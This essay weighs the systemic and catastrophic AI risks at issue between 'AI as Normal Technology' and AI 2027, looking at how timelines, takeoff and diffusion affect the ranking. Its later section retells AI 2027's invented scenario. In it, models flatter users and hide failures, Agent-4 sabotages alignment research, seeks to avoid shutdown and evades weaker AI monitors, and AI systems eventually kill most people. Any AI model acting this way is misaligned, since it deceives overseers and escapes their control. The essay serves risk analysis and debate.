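# Does ranking systemic AI risks above catastrophic ones depend on how fast AI advances?

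## Systemic risks, catastrophic risks, timelines, takeoff and diffusion

In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change societies profoundly. They expect people to keep AI under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They list slow social harms, among them inequality, job loss and concentrated power, and write that if AI is normal technology, these harms "become far more important than the catastrophic ones".

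That sentence ranks systemic risks above catastrophic ones if AI is normal technology, and leaves open how to rank them if it isn't. So a reader who doubts that AI will stay normal can accept it and still worry most about catastrophe. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities then advance very quickly, comes close to this position. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the AI 2027 team agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. The two groups define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and more cheaply. They disagree mainly about how soon it will arrive and by what route.

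A reader might accept that AI is a normal technology and still reject ranking systemic risks above catastrophic ones, because a normal technology can still help someone start a pandemic. If AI turns out not to be normal, catastrophic risks would not necessarily matter more, because very fast AI could also make inequality and the concentration of power much worse.

### What the risks are

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the dangers of AI into five types: accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. An accident is a failure in operation, and their example of a very bad one is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a vast scale. In an arms race, companies or countries deploy ever more powerful AI with too little oversight because careful competitors lose out. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities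 and has its own dynamics. That is a large omission in a ranking of dangers, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave the military race its own section in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI with ill intent. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a good everyday example, in which a criminal uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick out employees of a large company and write each of them a convincing email that leads to a fake login page. No single step looks malicious, and a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish fraud from marketing.

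Misalignment is an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. It happens when instructions fail to capture what the person wanted, even though nobody means harm and nothing has broken. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, which then ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They argue that firms would notice such behaviour early and shut the robot down. People who worry about misalignment mostly fear a cleverer system that behaves well in tests but misbehaves once it has enough power.

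A systemic risk is a large-scale social harm that goes beyond any one AI system. Translators, who according to Narayanan and Kapoor had already seen substantial job losses by early 2025, make a convenient case. One client after another switches to software, every program does what its buyer wanted, no buyer wishes translators ill, and at the end an occupation has lost much of its income. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI dangers, point out that responsibility for such harm spreads across so many actors that the usual ways of holding someone accountable fit badly. (The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "systemic risk" in a separate legal sense, for dangers that come with the most capable general-purpose models.)

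Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. The term describes the scale of harm, whereas misuse and misalignment are causes of harm. The standard example is an engineered pandemic. Hendrycks et al. cite an estimate that some 30,000 people already have the skill and access to create new pathogens, and they argue that AI assistants could multiply that number. They add that an outbreak can spread faster than any defence, as when the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of the United States population within 100 days of its detection. Most misuse, such as phishing, does far less harm, so the ranking compares systemic harm with only the extreme end of misuse and misalignment.

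Systemic and catastrophic risks overlap under some definitions. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and humanity can still recover, and existential when humanity cannot. They count economic collapse through mass unemployment, and surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, as possible catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss both in their overview of catastrophic risk. Under definitions this wide, job loss is both a systemic and a catastrophic risk, so ranking one category above the other means little unless "catastrophic" is limited to mass death, loss of control and extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to that narrower usage. They place systemic risks below the catastrophic level and consider them extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, by contrast, has argued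 that gradual damage can add up to an existential catastrophe.

### Four different speeds

"How fast is AI moving?" may mean any of four things, and people often use an answer about one as an answer about another.

*Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The stated level matters as much as the date. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor think such exams have almost no bearing on whether AI can replace a professional. Strong AGI is a far more demanding target. In the joint statement, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave strong AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Seven months earlier,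 they had given 2028, 2031 and 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years, and a slow one lasts decades. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the change, adapt the economy and put regulation in place, which is the usual reason for caring about takeoff speed. He expected that even a takeoff that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. He also sorted scenarios into a two-by-two grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and reported that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were safest. That view assumes that AGI could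 arrive early without a fast takeoff.

Whether AI progress is smooth or comes in *jumps* is a separate question from how fast it is. Suppose researchers measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish. If that length doubles every two months, it grows from one hour to 64 hours in a year without a jump. If it instead stays at one hour for five years and then reaches 64 hours with the next release, it has jumped, although its average growth was much slower. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. In 2025, OpenAI also came to expect steady improvement instead of one dramatic moment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

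In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts, because companies still have to build products and people still have to change how they work. They allow an exception for recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. If it proves possible, they think it could bring some sudden jumps in impact even while wide adoption lags. They add that AGI could arrive before or after recursive self-improvement.

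*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology's use through people, firms and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path from laboratory to society into stages, which Narayanan illustrated with AI coding in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. Large language models are the new method, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor. In adaptation, the last stage, software would be so cheap to make that everybody has programs tailored to them. Public release is only a small part of this process. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after "thinking" models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day, although hundreds of millions of people had access to ChatGPT.

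Three invented futures show how freely the four speeds can combine.

| | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI arrives | 2060 | 2031 | 2031 |
| From there to far beyond human level | 18 months | 3 years | 40 years |
| Jumps | one large jump at the start | none | none |
| Most firms and hospitals rely on it after | 5 years | 40 years | 5 years |

In Future A, a forecaster who says in 2030 that AGI is a long way off is right, but that forecast is no help in 2061. In Future B, statistics on jobs and output barely move for a generation while a few laboratories hold systems that far surpass any human expert. The danger then depends on who can access those systems and what the systems do, and slow adoption in places like hospitals determines neither. Office workers fare worst in Future C, where AI at about the level of a top human professional replaces them within five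 years, but overseers have four decades to adjust before any system is far beyond human level. Calling A "slow" and C "fast" doesn't show which future carries more catastrophic risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor rest their case mainly on the last row of the table. They hold that benefits and risks come chiefly from deployment, so their argument stands even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. But in the Asterisk statement they accepted that the normal technology view has failed if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. These positions are consistent because they believe no one can produce strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by training ever larger language models. They think it would need long feedback from real-world use, so a slow spread of AI would also delay strong AGI. If they are right, Future B cannot happen. *AI 2027* assumes no such limit, so a laboratory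 could have strong AGI while the rest of the economy has hardly started to adopt AI.

### Two meanings of "ranking"

"More important" can mean that one harm is larger than another, or that it deserves the next research grant or law. The two rankings can differ when one problem is easier to reduce. Suppose the expected harm from engineered pandemics is ten times that from mass surveillance, and a year of a parliament's attention would cut the pandemic risk by 0.1% and the surveillance risk by 5%. If the expected harm from surveillance is 1 unit, the year would prevent 0.01 units of harm if spent on pandemics and 0.05 if spent on surveillance, so the parliament would do five times as much good by working on the smaller problem. Different figures could reverse this result, so knowing which harm is larger isn't enough to decide which to work on first.

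The obvious way to measure the size of a risk is to multiply how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to do this for AI catastrophes. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but we have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They say they instead describe the median outcome, the middle of the range of futures they consider possible. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in twenty, the median future would contain no catastrophe. Someone who went by the median would then rank systemic harm first, while someone who multiplied might well rank catastrophe first, even if they agreed on all the facts and on how fast AI advances. Refusing to multiply is defensible when the probability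 estimates are this poor, but a one-in-twenty chance of disaster would still be important.

A law against one kind of harm can aggravate the other, which further complicates the second meaning. Nonproliferation policy, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, might help contain a dangerous system, but it would also concentrate the market, which is itself a systemic harm. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb and limit harm when it occurs, and would build it partly by making powerful AI widely available. They concede that this could make a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, harder to control. Many other measures don't require ranking the risks. For example, both groups behind the Asterisk statement want audits of frontier AI systems and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The ranking matters much more when a legislature considers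 licences for building powerful models, or a ban on releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

The ranking also depends on values. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would also prevent all future lives. Someone who reasons this way may rank catastrophic risks first even if catastrophe is improbable and a century away. Grey and Segerie report a related argument for giving priority to irreversible harm, because humanity would get no second chance.

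Some people put present harms first on moral grounds that don't depend on how fast AI advances. They hold, for instance, that if a faulty algorithm cuts off a family's benefits, the family has a claim to help today, and a danger which may never materialise cannot outrank that claim. Someone who expects strong AGI by 2030 and a takeoff within the following year could still hold this view. Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking, by contrast, depends on what AI turns out to be, since it begins with "if AI is normal technology".

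## The normal-technology case for putting systemic risks first

Narayanan and Kapoor write that they wanted to state a worldview, not defend a proposition, so their reasons for ranking systemic risks first lie scattered across the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Put in order, they come to five claims:

1. Benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.
2. AI methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds, and adoption takes decades.
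3. People can keep control of AI by means outside the model, such as audits and fail-safes, without first solving alignment, the problem of preventing misalignment.
4. Catastrophic misalignment is "speculative", which means nobody knows whether the true risk is zero.
5. Systemic harms come from people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests, as happened with the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

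"AI as Normal Technology" says its argument would survive arbitrarily fast progress in methods, but that applies only to the part about deployment and adoption. Ranking systemic risks above catastrophic ones also depends on the paper's claims about control, misalignment and self-interest, and faster progress affects each of those differently.

### From the laboratory to the world

Electric power is their main precedent for slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David found that electric dynamos barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners saw large gains from electrification only after they had redesigned their factories around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

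Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old.

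Slow adoption can hold back capability too. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because each round had to happen on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences or the knowledge an AI system needs exists only in an organisation's habits.

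An invented example shows why faster research might change little. Suppose a new diagnostic system takes four years of research, two years to turn into a product, five years of trials and fifteen years for hospitals to reorganise around it. Patients feel the full effect after 26 years. If AI cuts the research to one month, they still wait just over 22 years. Now suppose an attacker wants a system that finds software flaws, which takes four years of research and one month to put to use. If AI cuts that research to one month, the attack can come after two months instead of just over four years.

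Narayanan and Kapoor accept this difference in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), where they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their claim that AI's effects will take decades therefore applies to jobs, output and public services. It is still a claim about speed, one that allows for fast research but not fast adoption.

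The word "deployment" also has two meanings. It can mean any use of an AI system, including an AI company's use of its own model for research. In that sense, it is almost true by definition that harm comes from deployment, since a model can't cause harm unless someone runs it, but nothing follows about how long the harm will take. "Deployment" can also mean the spread of a technology through firms and institutions. That takes a long time, but it isn't obvious that the worst harms have to wait for it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise "primarily" from deployment, which leaves room for exceptions, and most catastrophes that people fear from AI would be exceptions.

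In the September 2025 guide to their essay, published in AI as Normal Technology, they give a reason not to worry too much about this. A long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effect on society, and individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points along it. Many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside the AI system, so a system couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They add that people shouldn't adopt their view because GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, was disappointing, or reject it because of a breakthrough tomorrow. This position is reasonable if the outside limits would hold against a much more capable system.

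### Control without solving alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. In their view, the worry is that capable systems will gain power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, and that people will then lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could keep an extremely capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more promising to keep the system from gaining power.

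Suppose an AI agent pays a hospital's suppliers. Under the security principle of least privilege, it can read invoices and prepare payments but can't change a supplier's bank details. A circuit breaker stops all payments if the day's total passes a set limit. The bank holds each payment for 24 hours so that staff can reverse it. A program that is simpler and more predictable than the agent flags odd requests, and auditors check a sample every month. None of these controls requires anyone to know what the agent is "trying" to do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon start approving requests without checking them, or the hospital would lose out to a less careful rival.

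Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to adopt such measures mostly out of self-interest, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the field. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit notorious for its lax approach to safety. They believe that safety helped cause these outcomes, but the evidence covers only a handful of companies in an industry where crashes are easy to see and to blame on someone. They offer social media as a contrary case. Harm there was hard to trace to a product, competition pushed firms towards more aggressive recommendation algorithms, and regulators acted slowly. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport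 and others to resemble social media, but the comparison doesn't show which of the two an office full of AI agents would resemble.

Speed matters to this argument because people need time to build controls and pass laws. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulation might fail if AI spreads too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. As of April 2025, they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

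The argument depends even more on how capable AI eventually becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor call the control problem "much more tractable" if AI systems don't become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. They think chess is unusual because computers win at it by calculating so much faster. In most work, they argue, people with good tools already come close to the best possible performance, or fall short because they lack knowledge that no amount of calculation would supply. Very fast progress would be much less dangerous if it stopped near the level of skilled people with AI tools, as they expect. But if they are wrong, controls designed by people might fail against a far more capable system, even one that took fifty years to arrive.

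Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act alone. He thinks people can win if they refuse to let AI act alone in ways that threaten their control. He also thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a disaster for dignity and democracy, even if the systems were aligned. He says preventing it will take policy, politics and hard work.

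So part of the control claim is a recommendation. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, reduces the normal technology view to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep people in charge and not skimp on safety. Newman notes that the appeal of capable AI would influence that choice, so speed could also undermine control in this way. A firm has little reason to remove its human supervisors while AI makes many mistakes. If AI becomes reliable in two years instead of twenty, the firm will be tempted to remove them before anyone has worked out what supervision should look like.

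### What makes a risk "speculative"

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a roughly 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Unless somebody intervened, the outcome was already determined, so the 2% expressed how much the astronomers still didn't know. Further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, a 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so observing the world more closely today probably wouldn't settle whether a war will happen.

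Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and could find out through further observation or research. The risk of the asteroid YR4 hitting Earth was speculative, but the risk of nuclear war isn't. They also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, because the danger depends on assumptions about future AI systems that may prove false.

Narayanan and Kapoor most doubt the assumption that an organisation would give a dangerously misguided system any real power, because they expect minor tasks, such as sending a robot to get paperclips, to expose its faults first. They take more seriously the fear of a system that hides its faults until it has power, and acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem because developers can inspect a model's internals, use AI to detect deception,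 and rely on defences elsewhere if detection fails.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples make this less reassuring. Epic's sepsis tool passed internal validation but failed on patients. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Narayanan and Kapoor use such cases to explain why organisations adopt AI slowly, but the cases also show that testing can miss failures that seem obvious afterwards. People discovered these failures once the systems were in use, but this works much less well against a system that hides its faults until it matters.

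The word "speculative" describes the kind of uncertainty, not the size of the risk. Few people would ignore a 2% chance of an asteroid strike. The sensible response is to study the risk further, and Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend public funding for research on AI risks. But they also hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they see a speculative danger as a weak reason to require licences for building AI models.

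The asteroid comparison depends on having time to investigate. Astronomers had about seven years between the 2% estimate and the possible impact, and they knew which measurements would settle the question. If an AI takeoff lasted only months, the risk would be just as speculative by the paper's definition, but researchers would have only those months to resolve it. They also haven't agreed on an observation that would show the risk of misalignment to be zero.

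### People who use AI for their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the word "speculative" only to misalignment, and say outright that the risk of bioweapons is real. They put systemic harm first because it comes from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, which amplifies society's existing instabilities. The Industrial Revolution brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and inequality, which helped socialism to rise, without any machine escaping human control. In his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan sums up the advice as "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

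The concern about systemic harms doesn't depend on AI advancing slowly. A firm that would use AI to weaken its workers' bargaining position over twenty years would presumably do it in three if it could. Faster progress would probably make systemic harms worse, because unions, courts and parliaments would have less time to respond.

The slow adoption that makes catastrophe less likely also makes mass unemployment less likely. Even translators now look like a weaker example of job loss than they did in 2025. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that employment of human translators had remained more or less stable and was projected to stay so for the next decade, although AI had nearly matched them almost ten years earlier. He also pointed out that the number of radiologists had grown despite a famous prediction that they would soon be obsolete. If he is right, the case for putting systemic risks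 first has to rely more on concentrated power, surveillance and damage to democracy than on unemployment.

Human self-interest also cannot explain why systemic harm should rank above misuse, since terrorists and criminals use AI for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor list terrorism, cyberwarfare, attacks on democracy and exploitative business practices together as things that worry them more than superintelligence. They need a separate argument to rank misuse lower, and in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they base it on the balance between attackers and defenders.

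They draw most of their evidence from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. But when malicious programs first spread from computer to computer over the internet, attackers were far ahead for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They argue that a would-be biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get.

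How well this works depends on whether defenders improve faster than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. If a new model makes attacks much easier, a hospital has perhaps a few months to prepare before any attacker can get a similar one. Faster AI progress would help only if the hospital adopted defensive tools just as quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt new technology slowly.

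### Accepting the economics without the safety case

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their 2025 guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The economic argument is that more capable AI won't by itself overcome the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it. They say such control doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. A reader can therefore consistently accept one argument and reject the other.

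In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discussed whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, he agreed that AI's effects on work would be slow, citing average growth and unemployment below 5%, but was much more worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and dangers that even AI developers haven't foreseen.

Someone who agrees with Thompson has little reason to put systemic risks first. If AI displaces workers only gradually while new models make attacks easier every few months, catastrophic misuse looks like the more urgent problem. The ranking therefore depends much more on the safety argument than on the economic one. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the economic argument has resonated particularly strongly with readers, but its popularity among people who run companies is poor evidence for the ranking.

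The two arguments aren't completely independent. Both assume that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against mixing parts of their worldview with parts of *AI 2027*, and say that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale. If AI can in fact far surpass people equipped with AI, a reader would have to reconsider both arguments, and the ranking might reverse.

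### Where the case leans on speed

Several passages limit how far Narayanan and Kapoor can claim that their ranking doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. The most direct describes a future in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 and much human work consists of supervising it. They say they don't know what would come next, just as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial society but couldn't have predicted computers. Stopping there is sensible if that future lasts for decades, and they justify it by rejecting fast takeoff. If a fast takeoff did happen, that period might last a year, and the ranking would apply only to that year.

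Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends on speed because they describe only the median outcome. That outcome would still be gradual if a fast takeoff had a 40% chance of happening, but not if it had a 60% chance. They give no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much evidence for a fast takeoff it would take to change their picture.

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest issue for this case. In the guide, they write that it isn't a crux for them, because a better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside an AI system. Narayanan has also said, in remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, that it would follow the usual pattern of slow diffusion. But in a footnote to the guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since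 they could still expect to be right after such an event, but with less confidence. Still, a development that would make someone doubt their whole thesis is close to what most people mean by a crux. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique from the AI Futures Project, predicts recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and says that it would make such bottlenecks moot.

The condition had become more prominent by July 2026. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had judged the AI community nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Narayanan's opening claim in his keynote was that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, perhaps recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future impacts very different from past ones. He said that he takes companies' plans to achieve recursive self-improvement seriously but isn't very worried about them. A company might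 announce it after automating little more than the tuning of its models, which engineers have done by machine for years. And even an AI that excelled at research couldn't shorten the clinical trials that a new cancer treatment needs. But this is a better reason to expect cures to arrive slowly than to expect danger to, because attackers wouldn't need clinical trials.

Leaving out military AI affects the argument about speed as well as its scope. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear power to explain why they don't expect countries to race each other into unsafe uses of it. An unsafe reactor mostly harms the country that built it, so there was never a nuclear power race like the race for nuclear weapons. They agree that nuclear weapons would be the right comparison for military AI. Armies don't lose customers when their systems fail, and a wartime government might accept risks that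 would bankrupt a taxi company. The market pressure and cautious regulation that slow AI down in hospitals and on roads would therefore be much weaker in the military, so at most their argument puts systemic harms ahead of civilian catastrophes.

"Faster AI" can mean faster research, faster adoption, or AI that goes further beyond human ability, and each puts pressure on different claims.

| Claim | Much faster research | Adoption in years, not decades | AI far better than people using AI |
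|---|---|---|---|
| Harm comes from deployment | Holds, if a laboratory's own use counts as deployment | Holds | Holds |
| Adoption takes decades | Holds for firms and hospitals, but not for attackers | Fails | Uncertain |
| People can control AI without alignment | Holds if people build controls in time | Weaker, because regulators have less time | Probably fails |
| Catastrophic misalignment is speculative | Holds, with less time to find out | Holds, with less time to find out | Holds in principle, but the danger looks more plausible |
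| Systemic harm comes from human self-interest | Holds | Holds, and the harm probably grows | Holds, but AI systems might add harms of their own |

Only the claim about adoption is directly about speed. The claims about deployment and human self-interest hold in every column, but neither shows that catastrophe is unlikely. The argument that it is unlikely depends on the control claim and, for misuse, on the balance between attackers and defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore say that arbitrarily fast research wouldn't by itself bring sudden economic change, but their ranking would hold under fast research only if controls and defences improved as quickly as the systems they have to contain.

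## The fast-takeoff case for putting catastrophic risks first

Members of the AI Futures Project doubt that controls and defences could keep pace with advancing AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and the blogger Scott Alexander expect AI to begin recursively improving itself within 2 to 10 years of 2025. They think capability would then rise so quickly that human checks outside the model would fail, and that faults that were a nuisance in weaker systems would become decisive. If they are right, there is a strong reason to put catastrophic risks first, because people would have one chance to prevent a loss of control, whereas most social harms leave time for a second attempt.

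### How AI speeds up its own research

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) present this as a story about OpenBrain, an invented American company that trains its models above all to do AI research. They picked 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower.

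They measure speed with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in the methods that turn computing power into capability. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. Better methods account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times faster, since the average of 10 and 1 is 5.5.

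| Date in the story | Leading system | Multiplier | What OpenBrain's staff still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Research, with AI assistants |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Manage teams of AI systems |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Manage AI systems that code better than any person |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Mostly struggle to keep up, though the best still help to choose research directions |
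| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Barely follow the work |

By December 2027 OpenBrain has a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, nine months after it automated coding.

These figures already allow for bottlenecks. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, yet research goes only 50 times faster because the copies have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Kokotajlo and his co-writers also expect diminishing returns. If human researchers would exhaust an approach in five to ten years, AI systems that make research 100 times faster would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days. They claim that progress would go a very long way before such limits stopped it.

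Support for that claim comes largely from the group's own model, which depends on estimates that nobody can yet check. In the 2026 podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told Filan that AGI could follow full coding automation within months or a year. He found a very fast feedback loop very plausible, but said he was very uncertain about how it would interact with diminishing returns.

Lifland also thinks that takeoff speed and timelines are closely linked. If AI automates coding within a year, that suggests each gain in capability takes relatively little computing power and research, so the next gains should too. By the same reasoning, a reader who expects automated coding only in the 2040s should also expect a slower takeoff. That would weaken the case for putting catastrophic risks first, because people would have longer to prepare and AI would improve less abruptly once coding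 was automated.

### How misalignment becomes decisive

OpenBrain gives its models a written list of goals and rules, but can't check whether training has made a model follow them. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and a small part rewards honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-3 therefore becomes very good at producing work that looks good. It flatters users, hides evidence of failure and uses statistical tricks to make dull results seem exciting. These incidents become rarer as training continues, but the safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

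So far this is a nuisance, and OpenBrain can still profit from the system. But people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so the company uses the weaker Agent-2 to help monitor it. Later it uses Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, which has its own goals of continuing to do AI research, gaining influence and avoiding being shut down. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the alignment research that might expose it.

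The safety team finds warning signs. Agent-4 performs better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as though the noise were disrupting an attempt to sabotage the work. Tools that inspect its internal activity also flag possible deception, but they are known for false alarms. A Chinese competitor is two months behind, and Agent-4 already runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

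The timing matters most for the ranking. In the version of *AI 2027* where the race continues, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public only in 2028, and *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the automation of most of the economy at about 2029. The AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030, after making sure they can survive without human help. In this scenario, the catastrophe is already unavoidable by the time most firms have reorganised around AI.

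The same story contains a lot of systemic harm. Junior programmers struggle to find work, 10,000 people protest in Washington, and by October 2027 the White House worries about unemployment and OpenBrain's power as well as misalignment. After people have lost control, Agent-5 helps the government handle unemployment so well that people who lose their jobs are happy to be replaced. A government that had put unemployment first would have counted 2028 as a success. The example is invented, but it shows why Kokotajlo and his colleagues wouldn't be reassured if AI's social effects were good.

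Kokotajlo's group doesn't claim that events will follow this exact course. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to AI systems developing the particular goals they have in the story. The story assumes that AI systems stop reasoning in readable English by the time they automate research. If they still reasoned in readable English, researchers would notice misalignment much more easily, and the group says its story would be more optimistic. In the alternative ending, the committee slows development, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and people stay in control.

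But even that ending relies on luck. Lifland told Filan that the group had tried to write a version in which people needed more than two or three months to solve alignment and still succeeded. They couldn't find a realistic way for governments to delay the race that long. The case for urgency therefore rests on both how capable the systems would be and how little time competition would leave.

### Alexander's critique of the normal technology view

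In his 2025 critique for the AI Futures Project, Alexander disputes six claims he attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor: advanced AI will spread slowly, its progress has strict speed limits, superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, control is enough without alignment, policymakers can set aside "speculative" risks, and they needn't prepare for distant ones.

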